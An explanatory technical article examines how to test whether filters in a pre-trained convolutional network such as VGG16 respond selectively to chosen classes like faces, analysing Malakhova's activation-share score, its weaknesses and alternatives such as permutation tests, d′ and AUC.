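# Testing whether a pre-trained convolutional network has filters selective for chosen classes

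## Convolutional filters and the classes they may respond to

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through layers of small learned pattern-matchers, or filters. The people who train it choose the labels it has to assign but not what each filter responds to, so a filter can end up responding strongly to something that has no label. The usual example is a filter that responds to human faces in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that many networks have been trained on. The most used version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs and 1,000 labels, none of which is "face". Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe the filter in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Their software displays every filter's responses live while somebody moves in front of a webcam, and this filter kept responding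 as the face changed in size, pose and lighting. It also responded to a cat and to lions.

A webcam is useful for studying one filter but poorly suited to examining several thousand, or to settling a question about a class picked in advance. In *Representation of Categories in Filters of Deep Neural Networks*, Malakhova (2018) proposed a more systematic method: showing the network labelled photographs of the classes of interest, recording how strongly each filter responds, and calculating the share of each filter's response that comes from each class.

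### What a filter computes

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, from the notes for Stanford's CS231n course, gives the example of a filter 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 colours deep, which has 75 weights plus one constant, the bias. The network slides the filter across the image, using the same weights and bias throughout. At each position, it multiplies the 75 numbers under the filter by the matching weights, then adds up the products and the bias. The resulting grid of sums, one per position, is the filter's activation map for that image.

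A one-dimensional example shows how such a sum can pick out a pattern. A filter with weights 1, 0, −1 fits at four positions along a row of brightness values 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2, and its outputs there are 0, 7, 7, 0. The output is zero where the brightness is constant and positive where bright changes to dark. Reversing the row gives 0, −7, −7, 0. Most networks of this kind then replace every negative number with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), so this filter responds to an edge that runs from bright to dark but not to one that runs from dark to bright.

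One layer holds many filters, each with its own map, and the next layer takes the whole stack of maps as its input. A 3 × 3 filter applied to 64 maps therefore has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and it matches a pattern of earlier responses rather than pixels. It could add the map of the filter above to the map of that filter's mirror image, and so respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Trained networks contain such filters. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a study of another image classifier, describes edge filters that respond this way because they combine pairs of earlier filters with light and dark swapped. After a dozen repetitions of this step, the patterns can become quite elaborate, and CS231n mentions honeycombs and wheels as examples.

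Papers use the word "unit" for different things. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* treats each of the 13 × 13 positions in each filter's map as a unit, so it counts 43,264 units in a layer with only 256 filters. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) calls an entire filter a unit. Malakhova also scores entire filters, with one number per filter per image. A count of "face-selective units" from one study and a count of "face-selective filters" from another may therefore differ by a factor of a hundred or more, even if the studies agree about the network.

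### VGG16 and the reuse of trained networks

Malakhova applied her test to VGG16, one of the networks that Simonyan and Zisserman built at Oxford's Visual Geometry Group and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). The 16 is the number of layers with weights: thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, then three fully connected layers. All the convolutional filters are 3 × 3.

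| Block | Convolutional layers | Filters in each layer | Size of each activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 |

That comes to 4,224 filters. The maps shrink because each block ends in max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in every 2 × 2 square. Pooling and stacking layers both widen the part of the image on which a response depends. That part is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second and 196 × 196, most of the picture, in the thirteenth. A filter in block 1 that responds more to faces than to cars must therefore be responding to patches at most five pixels across, which can contain edges and colours but are too small to show eyes above a mouth.

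The last pooling step outputs 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers. In the fully connected layers that follow, each node has its own weight for every number in the layer below, rather than a filter that slides across the input. The first two of these layers have 4,096 nodes each, and the third has 1,000, one per ImageNet label.

Simonyan and Zisserman needed two to three weeks on four graphics processors to train one such network. Most people with a classification problem have neither the hardware nor a million labelled photographs, so they start from a pre-trained network, which somebody else has already trained. They can continue training it on their own images (fine-tuning), or leave its weights unchanged and use its internal responses to describe each image (feature extraction). Simonyan and Zisserman used feature extraction. They removed the 1,000-label layer and trained a linear classifier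 on the 4,096 responses of the layer before it. On VOC-2007, a benchmark with 20 object categories, VGG16's features gave a mean average precision of 89.3, where 100 would mean that the classifier ranked all the images containing each category above all the rest. The best earlier networks pre-trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes had reached 82.4. On Caltech-256, with 60 training images per class, the classifier recognised an average of 85.0 per cent of the images in each class, compared with 77.6 per cent previously.

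Responses learned for one set of labels can therefore serve another set very well, which is why face filters might matter outside the laboratory. Someone who wants to sort photographs of faces with a network that was never trained on face labels would like to know beforehand whether it has suitable filters. Malakhova's test is meant to show whether a pre-trained network has helpful weights for a class and which layer has the most efficient detectors. Simonyan and Zisserman, however, got their results without inspecting any filters. They gave all 4,096 responses to the classifier, and its training determined which ones mattered.

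### Where the idea of selectivity comes from

Malakhova, of the Pavlov Institute of Physiology in St Petersburg, presents her measure as related to those neuroscientists use to estimate tuning curves. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) define a tuning curve as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. For many cells in the primary visual cortex, that property is the angle of an edge. The curve is bell-shaped and peaks at one angle, which researchers commonly use to label the cell.

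The label is convenient but can mislead, because a neuron's response can be most informative about stimuli other than the one it responds to most. Butts and Goldman calculated how much information the firing of a neuron with a typical bell-shaped tuning curve gives about each stimulus. When the firing varied little between presentations, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve, where a small change of angle changes the firing rate most. The stimulus at the peak was encoded best only when the noise was high (four times the level, in their example).

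Unlike angles, categories such as faces, cars and dogs have no natural order, so a category tuning curve is a few bars in arbitrary order. Neuroscientists have used such bars for decades. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* reviews the recordings that found cells responsive to faces in the temporal lobes of monkeys, and the brain scans that found areas with similar preferences in people. Cells further along the visual pathway respond over a wider area of the visual field and tolerate more change in an object's position and size, and roughly the same is true of deeper layers in VGG16. The best known of the human areas is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe. Its layout differs between people. *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants* sorts the face-selective patches there into three arrangements, with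 two separate patches, two that run together, or only one.

Anatomy alone doesn't show where the area is in a given person, so researchers find it with a functional localizer, a standard set of images and a standard comparison. The localizer in *Implicit Multisensory Associations Influence Voice Recognition* took four and a half minutes. Volunteers in a scanner watched alternating 30-second blocks of faces and objects, with a new picture every 600 milliseconds, and the experimenters looked for the parts of the brain that responded more to faces than to objects.

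Almost the same procedure can be used on networks. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* uses a localizer set made for brain scans, with 288 images each of faces, scenes, bodies, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counts as face-selective if its responses to faces are significantly higher than its responses to each of the other categories, compared separately. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* uses a cruder rule from work on monkeys, in which a unit counts as face-selective if its average response to 50 faces is more than twice its average response to 50 objects.

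Two weaknesses carry over with the method. First, the result depends on the comparison images. Schwarz, Kreifelts and colleagues (2019) found in *Properties of face localizer activations and their application* that the choice of control pictures can decide whether a brain region counts as face-selective. Second, "responds more to faces" is a loose description. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) point out in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* that it fits both a unit that responds only to faces and a unit that responds to everything but slightly more to faces.

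### Preferred images and labelled images

An older and more popular way to find out what a filter does is to look for the image it responds to most strongly. One version searches a collection of photographs and displays the few that produce the strongest response. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) adds a method for projecting a filter's response back onto the pixels that produced it. Another version, usually called feature visualisation, generates an image from random noise. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the filter's response, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the response, and repeats.

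Without constraints, the second version produces unrecognisable images. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows one made for the "bell pepper" output of an ImageNet network. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but no person would recognise it as anything. Constraints help a good deal. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, blurred the image slightly every few steps.

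Even a recognisable picture can mislead about what a filter responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a filter whose generated image looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the method had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the photographs that excited the filter included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, so the filter was responding mostly to fur. Another filter in the same network responds to cats, foxes and the bodywork of cars. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found a neuron that responds to turtles, divers, whales and sharks, for which the best short description is "something underwater". Yosinski and colleagues had a filter whose nine strongest training photographs all showed dogs' faces, but it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket, which those photographs didn't reveal.

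Malakhova objects to preferred images on similar grounds. She argues that such an image gives some idea of what the filter does, but no information "about the domain to which this input may belong". It also rests on a few picked examples, with no estimate of the variety of natural images that activate the filter. Labelled photographs address both complaints, because the labels supply the domain and the score includes weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest. The Network Dissection project at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, also uses labels, and scores filters by how well the region where they respond overlaps a labelled object. In networks trained only with labels for kinds of place, it found many filters that matched particular objects.

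A labelled test gives no score for a class missing from its test set, so a test with faces, dogs and cars would have missed the flowers on the blanket, as the nine photographs did. *Feature Visualization* adds that generated images help to separate what causes a response from what only correlates with the cause. Photographs of faces also show hair, necks and indoor lighting, and a face label covers all of these. The two approaches work better together, and Malakhova combined them by generating images for the filters she had selected by score.

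### What "the network has face filters" can mean

People who report face filters may be making any of several claims, and a score computed from labelled images measures only preference directly.

- Preference: the filter responds more to faces than to the other classes in the test. It may respond to those nearly as much.
- Detection: the filter responds to most faces and to little else, so that a strong response is good evidence of a face. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines how far such claims hold up by applying a range of selectivity measures to the same network.
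- Semantic content: the filter responds to faces as such. A filter for skin tones, or for two dark spots above a lighter patch, could pass a test of preference and perhaps one of detection, as long as the test set held nothing else with those features.
- Use: later layers draw on the filter's response when the network assigns its own labels. A filter can respond to every face in the world and make no difference to the output, if the weights that lead on from it are small enough.
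- Usefulness: the filter's response helps somebody with a new task, such as telling photographs with faces from photographs without. It can do so whether or not the original network makes any use of it, and a filter with only a mild preference for faces may still help when a classifier combines it with a few hundred others.

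## How the test scores a filter

Malakhova uses "selectivity" to mean the share of a filter's response that comes from one class. We call it "activation share" here because that is more exact and lets us reserve "selective" for filters that score high enough. The calculation has five steps.

1. Collect images of the classes of interest and label each with its class. Malakhova gathered hers from the Internet by tag, and the code she published, *CNN filters category selectivity*, under the username taneta, expects one folder of images per category.
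2. Run every image through the network, without changing any weights, and record the filter's activation map. The code uses the copy of VGG16 that comes with Keras, a software library. In TensorFlow's *VGG16 model for Keras*, every convolutional layer applies ReLU before it outputs anything, so no recorded response is below zero.
3. Keep only the largest number in each map. For a filter in block 5 this reduces 196 numbers to one, and for a filter in block 1 it reduces 50,176 to one. A node in the first two fully connected layers gives only one number per image, so this step changes nothing there.
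4. Rescale the filter's numbers so that they run from 0, for the image with the weakest response, to 1, for the image with the strongest.
5. Add up the rescaled numbers for the class, and divide by the sum for all the images.

The paper's first equation covers step 4 and its second covers step 5:

$$A_N = \frac{A - \min(A)}{\max(A) - \min(A) + \epsilon}$$

$$\text{Selectivity} = \frac{\sum A_C}{\sum A_N + \epsilon}$$

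*A* is the list of the filter's largest response to each image, and min(*A*) and max(*A*) are its smallest and largest entries. *A*<sub>N</sub> is the rescaled list, and *A*<sub>C</sub> is the part of *A*<sub>N</sub> for images of class C. The paper describes *A*<sub>C</sub> only as the part of an activation related to the category, but its entries must be the rescaled ones, because otherwise the score could exceed 1. ε is a very small positive number that prevents division by zero.

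### The range cancels

The rescaling looks more important than it is. Write *a*<sub>i</sub> for the filter's largest response to image *i*, and *m* for the smallest of these values in the whole test set. Leaving out ε, each rescaled value is (*a*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) divided by the range, max(*A*) − *m*. Every term in both sums of the second equation has the same divisor, so it cancels:

$$S_C = \frac{\sum_{i \in C}(a_i - m)}{\sum_{\text{all } i}(a_i - m)}$$

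Only subtracting the minimum affects the score. Dividing by the range doesn't change the shares, though it would matter for plotting or averaging the rescaled responses of several filters, because a filter with responses in the hundreds would otherwise dominate one whose responses never exceed 1. Multiplying all of a filter's responses by ten, or adding 50 to each, leaves every share unchanged. The shares for all the classes add up to 1.

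Keeping ε adds ε × (range + ε) to the denominator, which is negligible for any filter whose responses vary at all. But if a filter gives exactly the same response to every image, such as one that always outputs zero, all its rescaled values are zero, so it scores 0 for every class.

For example, a test set might have two images from each of the four classes Malakhova used: faces, dogs, cars, and pictures that people tagged "i-see-face", in which an object, shadow or cloud happens to look like a face. If the filter's weakest response to these images is 1 and its strongest is 9, the range is 8.

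| Class | Largest responses | After subtracting 1 | After dividing by 8 | Activation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 9, 7 | 8, 6 | 1, 0.75 | 14/27 = 0.52 |
| Dogs | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.375, 0.375 | 6/27 = 0.22 |
| Cars | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.125, 0 | 1/27 = 0.04 |
| Face-like objects | 5, 3 | 4, 2 | 0.5, 0.25 | 6/27 = 0.22 |

The fully rescaled column gives the same result, with faces accounting for 1.75 of a total of 3.375, or 0.52. If the filter had responded equally to all four classes, each would have had a share of 0.25, which is the chance level for this test set. The share for faces is above that level, so the filter prefers faces.

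If the filter's response to the car photograph had been 0 instead of 1, the calculation would have subtracted nothing from the other responses, and the face share would have been 16/34, or 0.47. This change in the weakest of eight responses, to an image that isn't a face, lowers the face score by about a tenth. With several hundred images, no single response affects the sums much, but the calculation still subtracts the response to one image, the minimum, from all the others.

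### Unequal classes

Malakhova writes that the approach "does not require class sizes to be equal". The calculation can be done with unequal classes, but its result depends on their sizes. Suppose the test set contains each of the two face images twice. The sum for faces goes from 14 to 28 and the total from 27 to 41, so the face share rises from 0.52 to 0.68, even though the filter and the pictures are the same.

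The reason is easier to see when the score is written with averages. If class C has *n*<sub>C</sub> images, and the filter's average response to them, after subtracting the minimum, is *μ*<sub>C</sub>, then

$$S_C = \frac{n_C\,\mu_C}{\sum_k n_k\,\mu_k}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Each class counts in proportion to the number of its images.

How much harm this does depends on how the score is used. Ranking filters by their selectivity for faces is fairly safe. Doubling the face images changes a share of *S* to 2*S*/(1 + *S*), which increases with *S*, so the order of the filters stays the same. A fixed cut-off is less safe, because more filters will pass it for the class with more images. Comparisons between classes can also be wrong. In the example, using each dog image three times gives dogs a share of 18/39, or 0.46, and faces 14/39, or 0.36. The filter now appears more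 selective for dogs than for faces, although every dog image still gets a weaker response than either face image.

Using class averages in place of class sums removes the problem:

$$S^{*}_C = \frac{\mu_C}{\sum_k \mu_k}$$

The averages in the example are 7 for faces, 3 for dogs, 0.5 for cars and 3 for face-like objects. The corrected face share is 7/13.5, which is again 0.52, and repeating the same face images doesn't change it. When the classes are the same size, the corrected and original scores are identical.

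A quicker repair is to divide the share by the class's proportion of the images, but this only partly works. Faces make up a quarter of the original set, and 0.52/0.25 gives 2.07. With the face images doubled, they make up four tenths, and 0.68/0.4 gives 1.71. The quotient falls because it compares the average response to a face with the average response to any image in the set, and extra faces raise the average for the whole set. A filter with no preference scores 1 whatever the class sizes, so the quotient is adequate for checking whether a filter is above chance in one test set, but it is unsuitable for comparing two test sets.

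Both repairs assume that the minimum doesn't change. Repeating an image has no effect on the minimum, but adding new images can lower it and can never raise it. Scores from a test set of 40 images are therefore not quite comparable with scores from a set of 4,000, even when they use class averages.

### A small difference can give a perfect score

A filter that gives 101 to every face and 100 to everything else gets a face share of 1, the highest possible, because subtracting the minimum of 100 leaves each face with 1 and every other image with 0. A filter that gives 100 to every face and 0 to other images also gets 1. Malakhova describes a score of 1 as meaning that all the activation occurred in the category of interest. This is true of the second filter, but for the first it is true only of the activation above the minimum. Without the subtraction, and with four equal classes, the first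 filter's face share would be 101/401, or 0.252, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance.

A score of 1 for the first filter is misleading as a measure of how much more strongly the filter responds to faces, since the difference is one per cent. But it could be right as a measure of how well the responses separate faces from non-faces. If the responses really were that regular, classifying every image with a response above 100.5 as a face would produce no errors, and a classifier trained on the filter's output could easily learn that rule.

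The responses of real filters vary more, which limits this problem. Suppose the same filter still averages 101 for faces and 100 for each of the other three classes, but its lowest individual response is 80. After subtraction the averages are 21, 20, 20 and 20, and the face share is 21/81, or 0.26, close to the chance value of 0.25. A very small preference produces a very high score only when the responses to all the other classes lie close together near the minimum. Otherwise the spread of responses pulls the score towards chance, although the size of this effect depends, oddly, on the single lowest response.

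The subtraction also affects filters that avoid a class. A filter that gives 100 to faces, dogs and face-like objects and 0 to cars has a share of 0.33 for each of the first three. Its share for faces is above chance, but "not a car" would describe its preference better.

These results depend on taking the minimum separately for each filter, as the paper describes. Applying the first equation to a whole layer, with one minimum for all its filters, would give different scores, although the range would still cancel. After ReLU, at least one filter in the layer is very likely to have a response of zero. The minimum would then be zero, so subtracting it would change nothing, and the filter with 101 and 100 would score 0.252 instead of 1.

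### What the maximum leaves out

Step 3 keeps the strongest response in each map and discards where it occurred, how much of the image the filter responded to, and how many times it responded. This suits a question about faces, because a face can be anywhere in a photograph and may fill only a small part of it. The maximum is the same for a small face in a corner as for a large one in the middle if the filter responds equally strongly to both.

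The usual alternative to the maximum is the average over the map, which can rank two images in the opposite order. Suppose a filter in block 5 gives 10 at one position and 0 at the other 195 for the first image, and 5 at every position for the second. The first image's maximum is twice the second's (10 against 5), but its average is about a hundredth of the second's (0.05 against 5). The maximum suits filters for compact objects, and the average suits filters for textures and backgrounds.

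Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, compared the average and the maximum in training. They trained two versions of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, one taking the average of each map just before the output and the other taking its maximum. The two versions classified images about equally well, with error rates of 35.0 per cent for the average and 35.6 for the maximum. The average was somewhat better for locating objects, with error rates of 43.0 per cent against 45.3 when each network had five guesses. Zhou and colleagues explain that low responses elsewhere in the map don't affect the maximum, so training with it encourages the network to find one distinctive part of an object, while training with the average encourages it to find all of them. For a test concerned only with which class an image belongs to, the maximum seems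 to work almost as well as the average. The comparison isn't exact, though, because these networks adapted to one method or the other during training, and Malakhova applies the maximum to an already trained network.

Taking the maximum of a filter's map also discards how many times a feature appears in the image. In *Multi-resolution Outlier Pooling for Sorghum Classification*, Ren, Dulay and colleagues (2021), who were classifying photographs of field plots into 100 sorghum varieties, give the example of a filter that responds to pink flowers. If a picture contains two flowers, the maximum counts only one, while the average dilutes both with the surrounding leaves and soil. Their solution averages only the positions at least two standard deviations above the map's mean. A similar rule would let a selectivity test distinguish an image with many instances of a class from an image with one,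 but it would add another setting to choose.

The maximum also depends on the number of positions. A filter in block 1 has 50,176 positions in each photograph, and most photographs probably contain at least one good edge. The maxima for different images may then all be high and close together, so the score depends on the small differences that remain after subtracting the lowest. Block 5 has only 196 positions, each covering much of the picture, so an image is more likely to contain nothing that excites the filter.

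Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared three ways of summarising each filter's map in a VGG16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects: the average, the maximum, and the square root of the sum of squared responses (the L2 norm). They counted face-selective filters with several established measures, and the average consistently gave fewer than the other two summaries. Malakhova's score wasn't among the measures, and this network had been trained to recognise faces, so the size of the effect could well differ in her test.

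### Conversion to the mean-difference index

Most later studies use a different formula, which compares the average response to one class with the average response to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, took it over from neuroscience:

$$I = \frac{\mu_{\text{class}} - \mu_{\text{others}}}{\mu_{\text{class}} + \mu_{\text{others}}}$$

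The index is 0 for a filter that responds equally to the class and to the rest, and 1 for one that responds only to the class. Morcos and colleagues always computed the index for the class the filter responds to most, so their values can't be negative. For a class chosen in advance, the index can go down to −1. They also averaged each map instead of taking its maximum. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) did the same, and tracked the same index through the training of a 50-layer ImageNet network.

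With *K* classes of equal size and a minimum response of zero, either score can be calculated from the other:

$$S = \frac{1 + I}{K - (K - 2)\,I} \qquad\qquad I = \frac{KS - 1}{(K - 2)\,S + 1}$$

A filter that responds twice as strongly to faces as to the average of the other classes has an index of (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 1/3. With four classes, its share is 2/(2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.40.

| Response to the class, compared with the others | Index | Share, 2 classes | Share, 4 classes | Share, 10 classes |
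|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Twice as strong | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Three times | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Nine times | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| No response to the others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A share means little without the number of classes. A share of 0.50 is chance with two classes, a threefold preference with four, and a ninefold preference with ten. Adding classes doesn't change the index, as long as the new classes get the same average response as the old ones.

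The conversion between index and share fails if the filter's weakest response isn't zero and only the share subtracts it. A filter that averages 10 for faces and 5 for each of three other classes has an index of 1/3, which converts to a share of 0.40. If its weakest response is 4, the share is actually 6/(6 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. The filter with responses of 101 and 100 has an index of only 1/201 but a share of 1, the maximum.

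Some versions of the index instead subtract a baseline that doesn't depend on the test images. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* measures every response relative to the network's response to a blank image, with all pixels at zero. This baseline has a clear advantage over the minimum because it stays the same when the test set changes, but responses can fall below it. If the average response is 1 above the baseline for faces and 0.1 below it for objects, the formula gives 1.1/0.9, or 1.22, which exceeds the intended maximum of 1. The study therefore sets the index to 1 when only the average for faces is above the baseline, and to −1 when only the average for objects is. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* applies the same rule to neurons in monkeys. Malakhova needs no such rule, because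 subtracting the lowest response in the set never produces a negative number.

### Other shares, and the spread of responses

*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) uses the score most similar to Malakhova's. It also divides the sum of a filter's responses to one class by the sum for all classes. Each response is first divided by the filter's maximum, which cancels out, as the range does here. Nothing is subtracted, and the score includes only the images that excite the filter most, up to 100 from ImageNet, each with at least 70 per cent of the filter's strongest response. In the worked example, only the two faces, at 9 and 7, would pass the 70 per cent mark, so the face share would be 1. With all eight images and no subtraction, it would be 16/35, or 0.46. Malakhova's score is 0.52 and, unlike the score of 1, includes the effect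 of the moderate responses to dogs and face-like objects.

Rafegas and colleagues count how many classes it takes to cover a set proportion of the response, then convert the count into an index that is 1 for a single class. With 100 images and ten classes, the index is still 90/99, or 0.91, so a filter that responds to a rather mixed set of classes can score high.

With only two classes, a minimum of zero and equal numbers of images, Malakhova's share is a formula that neuroscientists already use. *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain* compares a neuron's responses to two sounds by dividing the response to one by the sum of both. It notes that this index takes no account of how much the responses vary, and reports a second measure, d′ ("d-prime"), alongside it. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* defines d′ for faces and objects as the difference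 between the two average responses, divided by the square root of the average of their variances:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{face}} - \mu_{\text{object}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{face}} + \sigma^2_{\text{object}}\right)}}$$

A filter's face share can stay the same even when its responses to individual faces become much less even. If the responses to the two faces in the worked example were 15 and 1 instead of 9 and 7, with the other six unchanged, the filter would respond strongly to one face and hardly at all to the other. The minimum would still be 1 and the face responses would still add up to 14 after subtraction, so the face share would still be 0.52. The index wouldn't change either, because the average response to a face would still be 8. But d′ for faces against all the other images would fall from 4.1 to 1.0.

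A filter can also carry information that none of these formulas measures. Morcos and colleagues point out that a filter with a little information about every class would have a low index. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a filter's response reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results.

Different measures can pick out different filters, however. When Lado and Dobs examined single positions in the maps, up to 20 per cent were face-selective by the mean-difference index, but at most 3 per cent were by d′ or either of two statistical tests. For whole filters, d′ gave the highest figure, up to 35 per cent. Each measure had its own cut-off, so some of this disagreement may come from the cut-offs rather than the formulas.

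## What score counts as selective

An activation share ranges from 0 to 1, so calling a filter selective requires a cut-off. Malakhova used 0.01 in her test on VGG16 and reported the proportion of filters in each layer that passed.

### The VGG16 demonstration

Malakhova wanted to know whether a network trained on ImageNet processes faces even though it has no label for them. She used "300 random images of 4 categories": faces, dogs, cars and face-like objects. She doesn't state the class sizes, but an equal split would give 75 images per class. She chose these classes partly to give a clear illustration and partly to compare animate with inanimate things.

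Filters selective for cars and for face-like objects were common in the lower layers, which she suggests may reflect distinctive statistics in those pictures. Dog filters outnumbered face filters, which she had expected because more than a hundred of ImageNet's labels are dog breeds. Most face-related units were in the fully connected layers, which her plot leaves out, but the last convolutional layers (the third in block 4 and all three in block 5) also had many class-selective filters for their size. She then generated images for representative filters of each class. The images shared some features with real members of the class but could look corrupted.

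The paper gives no counts, so readers can't tell by how much dog filters outnumbered face filters. It has no error bars and no repeat with a second set of images, so the differences between layers could be specific to these 300 pictures. It also has no control network, such as a VGG16 with random weights, to show how many filters would pass without training.

The first two fully connected layers have 8,192 nodes between them, while all the convolutional layers together have 4,224 filters. If the same proportion of both were face-selective, 66 per cent of the face-selective units would be in the fully connected layers. Finding most of them there would therefore not by itself show that these layers specialise in faces.

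### The threshold of 0.01

Taken literally, a threshold of 0.01 would exclude almost nothing. A filter's four shares add up to 1, so they average 0.25, which is 25 times the threshold. If each class has the same number of images, a filter falls below the threshold for faces only if its average response to them, after subtracting the minimum, is less than 4 per cent of its average response to all the images. The filter in the earlier worked example would count as selective for all four classes, including cars, for which its share was only 0.04.

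Malakhova's results make this reading unlikely, because dog filters could hardly outnumber face filters if nearly every filter passed for every class. Her results also count against the possibility that she divided by the total response of a whole layer instead of a single filter. In a layer of 512 equally active filters, one that responded only to faces would then score 1/512, or 0.002, and fail, but she found many selective filters in layers of that size. She may have meant 0.01 above chance, which would put the cut-off at 0.26. This fits her results better but is a very lenient standard.

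The paper has no further detail. The README in taneta's repository names the notebook that plots the results but gives no threshold. It is therefore unclear what the 0.01 refers to, and so what the proportions in her plot mean.

### Chance level and the spread around it

The chance level for an activation share is the class's proportion of the test images, or 0.25 for four equal classes. A filter with no preference rarely scores exactly at chance, because its responses vary from image to image and one class happens to get slightly more of the strong responses. About half of all such filters would score above 0.25 for faces, so chance level can't be the cut-off.

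The size of the scatter depends mainly on the number of images. For *K* classes of *n* images each, the standard deviation of the share is approximately

$$\text{SD}(S) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K^3\,n}}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's responses after subtracting the minimum. If *σ* and *μ* are equal, four classes of 75 images give a standard deviation of 0.025. A share of 0.30 is then two standard deviations above chance, and roughly a hundred of VGG16's 4,224 convolutional filters would exceed it for faces even if none had any preference. With ten images per class, the standard deviation is 0.068, and the same number of filters would exceed 0.39.

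Some scores have an exact formula for the distribution expected by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses emergency-department records to look for neurons tied to single diagnoses in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Its selectivity score is also a share. Knauer and Rodner rank all the neurons by how much information each carries about a diagnosis, convert the rank into a measure of surprise, and divide a neuron's surprise for one diagnosis by its total across all diagnoses. If no neuron is selective, the probability of a share of at least *s* with *C* diagnoses is (1 − *s*)<sup>*C*−1</sup>.

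They then corrected for the number of neurons and diagnoses they had searched. The best neuron for predicting transfer to intensive care had a share of 0.73. If there were no preference, the probability of a score at least that high (the p-value) would be about two in a million. The best neuron for predicting death in hospital had a share of 0.53 and a p-value of 0.89, so that share, though more than half the total, could easily have arisen by chance.

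Their formula doesn't apply to Malakhova's share. With four classes, it implies a standard deviation of 0.19, nearly eight times the 0.025 above. The difference arises because each term in the formula comes from a single rank, while an activation share averages over many images.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test needs no formula. It estimates the chance distribution from the filter's own responses by assigning the class labels to the images at random:

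1. Calculate the filter's face share with the correct labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the images, keeping the number in each class the same, and calculate the face share again.
3. Repeat step 2 several thousand times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave a share at least as high as the correct labels did. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, and divide the first by the second. The result is the p-value.

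The worked example is small enough to check every possible labeling of the images. After subtracting the minimum, the filter's responses were 8 and 6 for the faces and 3, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2 for the other images. There are 28 ways to label two of the eight images as faces, and only the correct one gives the images labeled as faces a total response as high as 14. The p-value is therefore 1/28, or 0.036. No filter could get a lower p-value with so few images, however strongly it preferred faces.

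The test works with classes of unequal size, because shuffling the labels keeps the size of each class the same. It also shows when a perfect score could easily be due to chance. For example, if a filter responds to only one image and that image is a face, its face share is 1. If a quarter of the images are faces, about a quarter of the shuffles will also label that image a face and give a share of 1, so the p-value is about 0.25.

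Shuffling assumes that the images are independent. Ten photographs of the same person from one website are closer to one independent image than to ten, so a filter that responds to that person's red coat could get a very low p-value for faces. Such duplicates are easy to miss when images are collected by tag.

A criterion needs a minimum preference size as well as a low p-value, because even a tiny preference can produce a low p-value. The filter that gives 101 to every face and 100 to everything else gets the lowest p-value possible. Subtracting the minimum response doesn't change the p-value, because the minimum and the total response are the same in every shuffle. Lado and Dobs compared four criteria, one of which is a mean-difference index above 0.3. An index of 0.3 means that the response to faces is roughly twice the response to other images. With four equal classes and a minimum response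 of zero, it corresponds to an activation share of 0.38.

### INVERT

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduce INVERT, which scores a filter by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Across all pairs of one image from the class and one from outside it, the AUC is the proportion in which the image from the class gets the stronger response. A filter with no preference scores 0.5, regardless of the number or sizes of the classes, and one that responds more strongly to every face than to any other image scores 1. The AUC is equivalent to the statistic in the Mann–Whitney U test, so that test gives a p-value without shuffling.

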